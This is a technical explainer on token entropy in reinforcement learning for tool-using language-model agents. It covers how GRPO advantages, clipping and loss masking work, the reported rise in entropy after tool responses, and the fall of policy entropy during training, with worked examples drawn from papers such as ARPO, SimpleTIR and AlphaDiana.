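# Entropy after tool calls and entropy-guided rollouts in reinforcement learning for tool-using agents

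## How tool-using agents are trained and what token entropy measures

A language-model agent is a language model that can call outside tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, while it works on a task. It writes some text, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it gives an answer. In agentic reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, a scoring rule marks the attempts, and the model's weights are updated to make the better ones more likely. Training can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the attempts, so its results depend heavily on how much the attempts differ.

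A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out that distribution is. In tool-using agents, entropy often jumps in the tokens that follow a tool's response, while its average tends to decline during training. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARPO, a training method that samples extra continuations at those uncertain points. Its successor, Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization (AEPO), limits the extra sampling and also changes how the training update treats uncertain tokens. Whether such methods keep an agent trying different uses of its tools depends on what entropy measures.

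### One question through the training loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One example asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's perfume Curious was born. The trained model first writes out what it needs to find, then puts a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two tags. The surrounding software detects the closing tag, halts generation, sends the query to the search engine and adds the retrieved passages to the text so far. A passage names Britney Spears. After a little more reasoning, the model searches for her birthplace and finds that it is McComb, Mississippi. It then runs a third search, on McComb, which it did not strictly need, and answers. A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, misidentified the singer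 as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

An attempt, from question to answer, is called a rollout or trajectory. A tool step consists of one call, its response and the text the model generates next. Jin and colleagues cap a rollout at four actions. Their reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference string exactly and 0 otherwise, with no credit for well-chosen queries along the way.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. In ordinary text generation, the next state is just the current state plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. When the model calls a tool, the state also gains text that the policy did not choose, and a small difference in the call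 can return quite different text.

That text also has to be kept out of the training loss. The update raises or lowers the probability of each token, and a search trajectory may contain hundreds of tokens from Wikipedia. Training on them, according to *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), would encourage the model to generate external content when it should be learning when and how to search. Loss masking prevents this by marking each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if a tool returned it, and including only tokens marked 1 in the loss. The tool's response stays in the model's context, so it still influences everything the model generates afterward. The mask depends only on who produced the token, so *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence that the model writes up from them.

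Jin and colleagues compared training with and without the mask. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.303 with masking and 0.262 without, although the unmasked version did slightly better on two of the datasets. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the real search engine with a simulated one during training, reports a smaller gap for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 36.07 with masking and 34.53 without on a 100-point scale. Masking raised the average score in both papers, but the size of the gain seems to depend on the set-up.

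### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and still common algorithm, trains a second network to predict how well the model should do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, in which the model attempts the same question several times and the group's average serves as the yardstick. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of trajectory i is

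A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token the model generated in that trajectory receives this same number. Suppose an agent attempts the perfume question four times (the attempts here are invented):

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two searches, answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1.73 |
| No search, answers "Houston" | 0 | −0.58 |
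| One search, answers "Kentwood, Louisiana" | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two searches, answers "McComb" | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433 if we divide by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. (Dividing by one less gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.) The signal is coarse. The attempt in the last row ran the same two useful searches as the successful attempt and failed on the form of its answer, yet the update lowers the probability of its queries along with the rest of its output.

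The update itself compares the current policy with the one that produced the attempts. For each token, the importance ratio ρ is its probability now divided by its probability when the agent sampled it. Leaving out the optional penalty for drifting from a reference model, GRPO maximises the average, over trajectories and over the tokens within each, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range. Jin and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Take a token from the successful attempt. While its ratio lies below 1.2, raising its probability raises the objective; above 1.2 the clipped term takes over, the objective goes flat and the token stops contributing to the gradient. For a token with a negative advantage the flat region begins below 0.8. Clipping therefore restrains movement only in the direction the advantage is already pushing, and it comes into play only once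 the policy has changed since sampling. Jin and colleagues split each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 256, so the later half meets a policy that the earlier half has already altered. AEPO and some other methods change this rule for uncertain tokens.

If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.) The objective then no longer depends on ρ, and the model learns nothing from the question. A penalty for drifting from the reference model would still affect the update, but it carries no information about the task.

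How often a group contains both a success and a failure depends on its size and on how varied the attempts are. If an agent solves a question one time in ten and its attempts are independent, this happens in about 34% of groups of four, about 41% of groups of five (the size Jin and colleagues used), and nearly all groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. If the attempts don't vary, larger groups don't help. An agent that always solves half its questions and always fails the other half has 50% accuracy but produces no signal at any group size. Entropy collapse, a fall in entropy so large that repeated samples become nearly identical, is a practical concern for this reason.

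Some trainers work around uninformative groups. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) skips prompts that the agent has recently solved on every attempt and updates on the subset of rollouts whose rewards vary most. Simply enlarging the group has costs of its own: in a test by Jin and colleagues, groups of five learned faster than groups of one but ended with a lower average score, 0.350 against 0.410, and a greater tendency to collapse. (With a single attempt there is no group to compare, and GRPO reduces to the older REINFORCE algorithm.)

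Scoring rollouts against their group can also wrongly discourage tool use. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models that could answer with or without tools, and only about 30% of rollouts called one. On questions where some rollouts called a tool, all the tool-using rollouts failed about 40% of the time, while all the rollouts without tools failed about 25% of the time. When all the tool-using rollouts fail, their tool calls get an advantage of zero if the rest of the group also fails, and a negative advantage if a rollout without tools succeeds. In the second case, the agent learns to call tools less on those questions.

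### Token entropy

At each position the model assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. The token entropy there is

H = −Σ p log p

summed over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The likely token contributes 0.030 and each of the others 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats. If all four have probability 0.25, the entropy is log 4, about 1.39 nats, the most that four options allow. Entropy is a property of the distribution, as Dong and colleagues point out, and not of whichever token the model happens to draw. A very improbable token can come out of a low-entropy distribution.

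Temperature changes the distribution before sampling. The model computes a raw score for each token, the software divides the scores by the temperature τ, and an exponential formula (the softmax) turns the results into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. The lopsided example has an entropy of 0.17 nats at τ = 1, about 0.80 at τ = 2 and 0.003 at τ = 0.5, while the even one stays at 1.39 at any temperature. So entropy figures from runs at different temperatures are not directly comparable. Raising the temperature is also an imprecise way to get variety, because it makes the spelling of a search query more random as well as the decision to search.

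Entropy varies widely between tokens. In the chain-of-thought answers that *HTPO* (2026) examines, it is lowest where a token merely finishes a word or sentence, while high-entropy tokens tend to set the direction of the reasoning. This pattern is the main reason for treating high entropy as a sign of a decision worth exploring, but it is only a tendency and comes from text without tools.

### Four things that go by the name of exploration

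Papers in this area use "exploration" for at least four quantities. Two of them are token entropy, defined above, and policy entropy, which is token entropy averaged over many generated tokens. Trainers usually plot policy entropy against training steps, but the average doesn't show where the uncertainty was. A trajectory with 0.17 nats at every token has the same mean as one with 1.39 nats at 12% of tokens and zero at the rest, although only the second has anything resembling forks.

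Token entropy does not measure how much trajectories differ in meaning. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls it "locally blind" because a model can keep it high by randomising among tokens that look plausible locally but do not lead to a correct solution. The paper is about correctness in mathematics, but the argument also applies to meaning. Entropy computed over whole trajectories has the same limitation. By the chain rule of probability, it equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the way (plus any randomness in the tools), and it counts two paraphrases of one plan as two outcomes. To compare meaning, a person or a model has to read the trajectories. *LaDi-RL* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge what share of sampled solutions followed distinct strategies. The share was 0.18 to 0.22 for two methods that explore token by token, and up to 0.52 for the paper's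 own method, which varies a latent representation of the whole trajectory.

Variety in tool use is narrower still. It covers whether an agent calls a tool, when it does so, which tool it calls, and with what arguments. For an agent, this kind of variety may matter most. How often an agent uses tools can change independently of how varied its text is. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained agents that could crop an image before answering. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, their tool use fell towards zero while accuracy improved. A bonus for successful tool use raised it from about 20% of rollouts to 100%, but the text of the rollouts grew more repetitive both with and without the bonus.

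Tool variety can also be measured directly. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) applies the entropy formula to the choice of tool instead of the choice of token, and names the result tool entropy. An agent that sends 90% of its calls to search and 10% to Python has a tool entropy of 0.33 nats. *DIVE* (2026) counts the distinct tool types in each task and the unique sequences of calls. Of the two training sets it compares, the one with fewer calls per task (11.1 against 15.2) used nearly twice as many types of tool.

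Token entropy can be high even when an agent's tool use doesn't vary. In the perfume question, after the agent reads that Curious is a Britney Spears fragrance, its next word might be equally likely to be "So", "Now", "Next" or "Okay". Token entropy would then be 1.39 nats, high enough to mark the spot as a place to sample more continuations. But if all four openings lead to the same query, "Britney Spears birthplace", sixteen extra samples would all make the same tool call. If their answers also agree, they would provide no learning signal.

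Real agents sometimes settle on a tool call before they start writing it. Kang and colleagues took the reasoning that an agent wrote before its first tool call, sampled 16 continuations from it, and had a language model group the resulting calls by intent. The calls fell into about three groups on average, so there were usually alternatives to explore, but for roughly 30% of the reasoning passages they all fell into one group. The number of groups reflects only differences in intent, so it doesn't show how high token entropy was in those cases.

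Entropy can also be low at a position where the model is choosing between very different actions. For example, a model might search with probability 0.97 and otherwise open a Python call, open a browser or answer outright, with probability 0.01 each. The entropy there is only 0.17 nats, so a rule that selects high-entropy positions would skip it. In five independent attempts from that position, the chance that at least one does something other than search is about 14%.

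## The rise in entropy after a tool response

ARPO grew out of a pilot study in which Dong and colleagues measured token entropy in two kinds of agent, one that answered knowledge questions with a search engine and one that solved computational problems with a Python interpreter. Entropy, computed over the full vocabulary, rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. It also tended to rise early in reasoning, but it stayed below the level that followed a tool response. Search results raised entropy more than Python output did.

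They attribute the rise to the tool's response coming from outside the model and following different patterns from its own reasoning. This creates uncertainty about how to continue, often more than the original question did. They explain the difference between the tools by noting that search engines return informative prose, while Python returns fixed numbers.

Other work has since built on this observation. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2025) calls entropy-guided exploration of high-uncertainty tool steps the mainstream approach in agentic reinforcement learning.

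### How much the pilot supports

In the section of the ARPO paper on the pilot, Dong and colleagues don't name the model, give the number of trajectories, or report how much the rise in entropy varied from call to call. This variation matters because ARPO determines separately for each call whether to branch. If entropy jumped by 1.2 nats after a quarter of the calls and did not change after the rest, the average would still rise by 0.3 nats. Their descriptions of how regularly the effect occurs also differ. In the introduction to the July 2025 version, they write that the first tokens after each round of feedback "consistently" have high entropy. In the abstract published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they write that models "frequently" become more uncertain after tool steps.

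Task type confounds the comparison between tools, because the search agent worked on knowledge questions and the Python agent on calculations. Giving one agent both tools and a single set of questions would allow a cleaner comparison. ARPO's Python interpreter also returns an error message instead of a number when the code fails. An error arguably leaves the agent with more options than a result does, since it can fix the code, rewrite it or give up on computing. The pilot's results do not separate errors from successful runs.

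### Three possible explanations

One possible explanation is the mismatch that Dong and colleagues describe. When a model continues its own reasoning, nearly all of its recent context is text that was likely under its own predictions. A block of web snippets is not, and the model may predict less confidently after it. But text that is hard to predict doesn't always make the continuation uncertain. The digits of a Python result such as 1.0346 are hard to guess, yet the model may be almost certain to report that number as the answer once it appears. Entropy after a tool response depends on how tightly the response constrains the continuation, which is separate from how improbable the response was.

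The rise could also reflect a real choice about what to do next. After reading a search result, an agent can search again with different words, follow up a name in the passage, check the claim, or give its answer. In the perfume example, the agent has one obvious next step after a passage that names Britney Spears, but it would have several after two passages that credit the perfume to different singers. Some of the uncertainty may also be about whether to stop. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) lists overthinking after a tool result as a common failing of tool-using models, along with making too few or too many calls.

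The third possibility is that entropy may be high at the start of any turn, with or without a tool response, because a turn can open in many equivalent ways ("So", "Now", "Okay"). The pilot offers some evidence against this, because entropy was lower at the beginning of a trajectory, which is also the beginning of a turn. But that baseline may be artificially low, because models often open an answer with a predictable phrase that restates the task.

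These explanations make different predictions about what happens if an experimenter keeps everything before the response fixed and changes the response or the model:

| Change | If foreign text causes the rise | If a real choice causes it | If any new turn causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the response in the model's own style, keeping the facts | Smaller rise | Same rise | Same rise |
| Replace the response with a bare instruction to continue | Little or no rise | Rise only if the next step was already undecided | Same rise |
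| Make two retrieved passages contradict each other | Little difference | Larger rise | Same rise |
| Fine-tune the model on examples of tool use | Smaller rise | Rise remains where several steps are reasonable | Smaller rise if openings become standard |

Such a test could use existing methods. The simulated search engine in *ZeroSearch* can supply passages in a chosen style, and Kang and colleagues' method of grouping sampled tool calls by intent would work just as well from the first token after a response. The pilot by Dong and colleagues has no such control, so it shows that entropy rose in the agents they tested but not why. More than one explanation could be right. Unfamiliar text might cause most of the rise in a model that has never seen tool output, while real choices might cause most of it in a model that has.

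### Low-probability tokens and unstable training

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of the foreign-text explanation in *SimpleTIR*, and they treat the effect as a danger to training. They trained Qwen2.5 base models (models with no fine-tuning on instructions or tool use) of 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with Python. Training ran smoothly when each attempt was a single response with an optional block of code. But when the model could read the output of its code and continue over several turns, performance collapsed and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient used in each update) spiked repeatedly.

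According to Xue and colleagues, the interpreter's output is unlike the text the model learned from, and reading it makes the model's next tokens more random. The model therefore sometimes samples tokens to which it gives very low probability. Those tokens join the context for the next turn and push it further from familiar text. Masking the tool's output in the loss does not stop this, because the output still affects what the model writes next. In one trajectory they present, the model's tokens had high probability in the first turn, low-probability stretches appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense.

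A single trajectory shows that the drift can happen but not how often. Comparing one turn with several doesn't isolate the effect of foreign text either, because attempts with several turns are also longer and have more places to go wrong. Scores from before training do suggest that base models handle the tool format badly. Xue and colleagues report that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when it answered in text, and 18.0 when it could use tools. The 32-billion-parameter model's score dropped less, from 43.1 to 37.0.

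A low-probability token does not imply high entropy, and the difference matters for the gradient. Xue and colleagues derive the size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores at one position. For a drawn token c it is proportional to the importance ratio, to the absolute value of the advantage, and to

√(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

where P is the model's distribution and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of four tokens the last factor works out like this:

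| Distribution | Token drawn | Entropy (nats) | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | The likely one | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | An unlikely one | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 each | Any | 1.39 | 0.87 |

(The value 1.39 appears in two columns by coincidence.) The largest gradient comes from an unlikely token drawn from a confident distribution, where entropy is low. So the finding that tool feedback leads to low-probability tokens supports part of the ARPO pilot's explanation, but it does not replicate the rise in entropy.

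The importance ratio can make matters worse, because clipping sets no upper limit on it for a token with a negative advantage. Suppose the model drew a token with probability 0.0001, and earlier updates in the same batch raised that to 0.001. The ratio is now 10, which makes the gradient ten times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. A token that started at 0.5 cannot have a ratio above 2, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

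Xue and colleagues identify a second kind of damage. Low-probability tokens are more common in later turns, and when a trajectory fails at the end, the update also penalises its sound early turns. The model then learns to avoid using several turns and gradually returns to answering in one.

To stabilize training, Xue and colleagues drop from the update every trajectory that contains a "void turn", a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model, the method scored 50.5 on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), against 22.1 for a text-only baseline. The filter does not use token probabilities. When they instead filtered directly on very low token probabilities or very high importance ratios, training remained unstable. They attribute this to thresholds that are hard to tune and to the unsolved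 problem of good early turns being blamed. The result may also mean that low-probability tokens are partly a symptom of a trajectory that has already gone wrong.

The results of SimpleTIR and the ARPO pilot are also harder to reconcile than their shared explanation suggests. SimpleTIR traces instability to feedback from a Python interpreter, but in the pilot, Python raised entropy less than the other tool did. A difference in prior training might account for this. An unfamiliar format can destabilize a base model even when the content is only a number. To reduce this risk, Xue and colleagues dropped the usual chat formatting and introduced each output with a plain-text label.

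### Entropy under different harnesses

What a model reads after a tool call also depends on its harness, the software that prompts the model, runs the tools, handles errors and decides what goes back into the context. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing harnesses and used it to pair three open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6) with three open-source harnesses (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode). The baseline was a "direct" condition in which the model answered once without tools. They did not train the models further.

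Their main entropy analysis covers Qwen and Gemma on AIME 2026, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. They report that entropy often fell after tool feedback, both in trajectories that ended with a correct answer and in those that ended with a wrong one.

This result may be compatible with the ARPO pilot, although it appears to contradict it. Zhou and colleagues plot mean entropy against position after the tool's response, beginning with the first token the model writes. A falling curve therefore shows that entropy declines over the turn, but not whether entropy at the first token was higher or lower than in the text before the call. A jump followed by a gradual decline would produce the same curve, and Dong and colleagues describe a jump confined to the first 10 to 50 tokens.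 The result does show that growing confidence after a tool call is not a sign that the answer will be right.

Two further analyses use Gemma on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that include images. One groups trajectories by their number of tool calls. Under OpenClaw, mean entropy was highest in trajectories with one call and lower in those with more, and it was similar for correct and wrong answers. Under OpenCode, the mean entropy of wrong trajectories rose with the number of calls and peaked at about four. Among trajectories with six or more calls, correct ones had higher entropy than wrong ones.

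These curves compare different trajectories, so they do not show how uncertainty changes within one. An agent that calls a tool six times is probably answering a harder question than an agent that calls it once, and that difficulty could explain the difference in entropy. The averages also cover whole trajectories, including text far from any tool response.

The other analysis compares mean entropy with the length of the output. In the direct condition and under OpenCode, wrong answers included a tail of long trajectories with low entropy. Under OpenClaw, correct and wrong trajectories largely overlapped. Under ZeroClaw, where Gemma made little use of tools, wrong trajectories had higher entropy on average than correct ones. With the model and the benchmark held constant, the relation between entropy and correctness changed direction with the harness. This makes it risky to carry an entropy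 threshold from one harness to another, even for the same model. (Whether a change in entropy can mark an individual call as good or bad is a separate question, which needs evidence from single steps.)

Zhou and colleagues follow one question through all three harnesses, and the example suggests why the harness might matter. Qwen had to find a numerical minimum for a problem from Humanity's Last Exam, and it reached the same answer each time. Under OpenClaw, its first computation failed, the harness returned a structured error, and the model corrected its code. Under ZeroClaw, a security policy rejected one of its commands before later ones went through. Under OpenCode, the harness accepted the command and returned the result. Errors, refusals and numerical results are all tool feedback, but they call for very different next steps, so a study that averages over them will get a result that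 depends on how often each occurs.

AlphaDiana extends the evidence to models larger than the 3-to-14-billion-parameter models in the main ARPO experiments, but not to coding tasks. Zhou and colleagues also ran Qwen and Gemma on 50 software-repair tasks and 89 command-line tasks, but they report entropy only for the question-answering benchmarks. They report no entropy for Kimi, the largest of the three models. Coding would be a demanding test of the pilot's claim about tools, because coding agents receive tool responses that range from a one-line confirmation to hundreds of lines of source code or test failures.

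### How measurement choices change the result

Dong and colleagues computed entropy over the model's whole vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues recorded only the K most likely tokens at each position, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1 and computed entropy from those. The rescaled figure can never exceed log K, and it ignores the probability of all other tokens. In an extreme case, the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that before a tool call the model gives five tokens a probability of 0.2 each. After the response it gives one token 0.4, four others 0.05 each, and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over a thousand more. Full-vocabulary entropy rises from 1.61 to 4.10 nats, while entropy over the top five falls from 1.61 to 1.10. Real distributions rarely have a tail this heavy, but the SimpleTIR account predicts a heavier tail after unfamiliar text, so top-K entropy is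 a poor way to test it.

The measured change also depends on how many tokens are averaged. Suppose entropy averages 0.3 nats before a tool call, 1 nat over the first 10 tokens after the response, and 0.2 nats over the rest of the turn. Mean entropy more than triples if only those 10 tokens are counted. Over 50 tokens it rises slightly, to 0.36 nats, and over 500 tokens it falls to about 0.22. Averages over whole trajectories, such as those in the MMMU-Pro analyses, could therefore hide a short spike completely.

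The choice of baseline can produce a rise in entropy even if the tool response has no effect. The last tokens before a response belong to the tool call, and many of them are easy to predict because they are closing tags, brackets or names copied from earlier text. Almost any new sentence would look uncertain by comparison. ARPO's branching rule avoids this by comparing the tokens after a response with the opening tokens of the same trajectory, but that brings back the problem of stock openings. A better baseline for testing the effect of tools would be the start of a later turn that doesn't follow a tool response.

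Pooling tokens from many trajectories gives long trajectories more weight. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when they counted types of reasoning step. In Gemma's wrong answers under ZeroClaw on Humanity's Last Exam, tool use made up 61.0% of the pooled steps, but all the tool steps came from one of the 75 trajectories. When they averaged the share within each trajectory, it was 1.3%. An entropy curve pooled over tool calls could be distorted in the same way, since one agent stuck in a loop of failed calls could contribute more points than dozens of ordinary attempts.

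Temperature affects how much entropy rises as well as its overall level. Moving from the lopsided four-token distribution (0.97 and three times 0.01) to the even one adds 1.22 nats at a temperature of 1, 1.38 at 0.5 and 0.59 at 2. On the AIME problems, Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p setting of 0.95, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Entropy computed before that cut includes tokens that the agent could not have sampled.

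Prior training may matter most. Xue and colleagues worked with base models unfamiliar with tool output. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 54,000 examples of tool use before reinforcement learning, to keep rewards from collapsing early in training. If unfamiliar text causes much of the rise in entropy, this fine-tuning should reduce it, and a measurement taken beforehand would overstate the rise during reinforcement learning. The pilot section does not specify which stage of training its agents had reached. Reinforcement learning also changes the model with every update, so a threshold that identifies unusual uncertainty at the start of a run may identify something else, or nothing, by the end.

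## The fall in policy entropy during multi-turn tool training

Average entropy can fall steadily during training even if entropy still jumps after every tool response. The ARPO pilot compared entropy at different positions within a trajectory, whereas a training curve compares successive versions of the model, and each point on it averages over all the tokens that one version generated.

Suppose an agent generates 600 tokens per trajectory, 90 of them shortly after a tool response. Early in training, entropy averages 1 nat on those 90 tokens and 0.5 nats on the rest. Late in training, the averages are 0.3 and 0.1 nats. Policy entropy, averaged over all 600 tokens, has fallen from about 0.58 nats to 0.13. The jump after a tool response has shrunk from 0.5 nats to 0.2, but entropy there has gone from twice the level of the other tokens to three times. A rule that branches when entropy rises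 by a fixed number of nats would trigger less often late in training, despite the larger relative increase.

It is unknown whether real agents change in this way. No published study appears to track the entropy of the first tokens after a tool response throughout training. The closest data are in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same examples as ARPO and ran it on three web-search benchmarks. For each tool call, they compared the mean entropy of the reasoning just before it with that of the reasoning just after. Before reinforcement learning, entropy fell by 0.025 nats after calls that a judge model rated useful and by 0.003 nats after the others. Training increased these drops to 0.067 and 0.041 nats under one of their two reward schemes, and to 0.035 and 0.010 nats under the other.

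Both schemes rewarded the agent for calls followed by a fall in entropy, so the result may only show that the reward worked. Averaging over whole passages could also hide a short jump in entropy. The comparison does not include plain GRPO or ARPO, so it does not show what happens to the jump in ordinary training.

### How rewarding success lowers entropy

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, includes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070. The guide describes the decline as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of tokens that led to success, which narrows the distribution. The model then samples fewer alternatives and finds fewer new ways to succeed, so later updates reinforce an even smaller set of behaviours.

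Whether rewarding a token narrows the distribution depends on how likely the token was to begin with, although the guide treats the narrowing as true by definition. Raising a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 usually lowers entropy, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 usually increases entropy because the distribution becomes more even.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, make this precise. A small update changes entropy by minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its raw score. If the update changes scores in proportion to advantages, with step size η, then at each position

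ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), A(a) )

Here a is a token drawn from the policy π, and A(a) is the average advantage of continuing with that token. When likelier tokens have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, whereas entropy rises when unlikely tokens have the higher advantages.

Take a search agent that has just read some passages, and treat its next decision as one token with three options. With a step size of 0.1 and invented advantages, a single update gives:

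| | Search again | Answer | Run Python | Entropy before (nats) | Entropy after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the update | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Advantages if the usual choice works best | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Advantages if the rare choice works best | −0.5 | 0 | +3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Reinforcement learning could therefore raise entropy in principle. In practice, a pretrained model's likely choices are often its better ones, and rare choices often go unsampled. A token with probability 0.01 appears at a given position in only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, so the update usually cannot reward it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) credits both Cui and colleagues and a separate 2025 analysis by Liu with showing that tokens with strongly positive covariance are the main cause of entropy collapse.

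*UloRL* (2025) tested a closely related explanation in single-turn training. It changed the update to leave out tokens in successful attempts that the model already predicted with very high probability. Entropy gradually fell in all three models under ordinary training, but rose when those tokens were left out. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the training didn't involve multi-turn tool use.

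In the last step, the attempts within a group become more alike. If the agent in the table searches again with probability 0.6, all eight attempts in a group will do so only 1.7% of the time. At a probability of 0.95, all eight will do so 66% of the time. Attempts that make the same decisions tend to earn the same reward, so learning on that question stops, and the update does nothing to bring back the options the agent no longer samples.

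### The relation between entropy and reward

The main evidence for a general relation between entropy and reward comes from single-turn training. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. According to a June 2025 summary of the work, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain in the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of training.

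An exponential curve fits the relation well:

R = −a e^H + b

R is performance on held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. As entropy approaches zero, R approaches b − a, so the curve implies that more training of the same kind will not raise performance above that value. The curve is nearly straight at low entropy. For a run that starts at 0.3 nats, the formula predicts that losing 73% of the entropy brings 76% of the possible gain, whatever the values of a and b.

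Cui and colleagues then tried to slow the fall with two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. The methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points on a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's gains were 15.0 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 points on AIME 2025. These results support the idea that some of the lost entropy was useful.

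The curve describes runs in which entropy fell freely, and it doesn't show that low entropy by itself limits performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that ranking them by final score gave a different order from ranking them by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500 when they always chose the most likely token. The best 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.2%. But this measure doesn't depend on variety, so a model could keep its score after losing the ability to produce different attempts.

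In the same comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and did not recover. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every attempt now failed, so most groups had uniform rewards, and most updates had no high-covariance tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Slowing the loss of entropy did not prevent groups from becoming uninformative through repeated failure.

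### Entropy measurements from tool training

In *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to use a search engine and a Python interpreter. The training data mixed factual questions, mathematics, and questions that need both a lookup and a calculation. The method adapts DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups of attempts that all earn the same reward and lets a token's importance ratio rise to 1.28, instead of the usual 1.2, before clipping. The higher limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, which should slow the loss of entropy. The agent made eight attempts per question, with up to four tool calls in each.

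In Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run, policy entropy fell from about 1.6 to 0.2. They contrast this with standard DAPO training, where they say entropy stays at around 0.6, and suggest that tool calls may reduce entropy. The comparison is weak evidence for that because they do not specify the model, data or reward behind the 0.6 figure, or whether the model had access to tools. Their own model's responses also became much shorter during training. If predictable text such as tags and routine code made up a larger share of the shorter responses, average entropy would fall even if the agent's choices at important decisions stayed as varied as before.

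Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E3-TIR*, measured both policy entropy and how similar the agent's attempts were to one another. They studied a common two-stage recipe in which a model first learns from about 52,000 demonstrations of tool use and then trains with GRPO on 10,000 tasks, using Python and a Wikipedia search engine. Policy entropy fell sharply during the second stage. To compare the attempts, they converted the agent's reasoning into embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together), reduced their dimensions, and ran DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without a preset number of them. Late in training, the attempts formed markedly fewer clusters. They also applied this analysis to a model trained by reinforcement learning without the demonstrations.

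This is more direct evidence of lost variety than an entropy curve because it compares whole attempts. But the number of clusters depends on how close two points must be to count as neighbours, and Guo and colleagues embedded the agent's reasoning, not its tool calls. In two trajectories, the agent could reason in nearly the same words and send different queries, or reason differently and send the same query.

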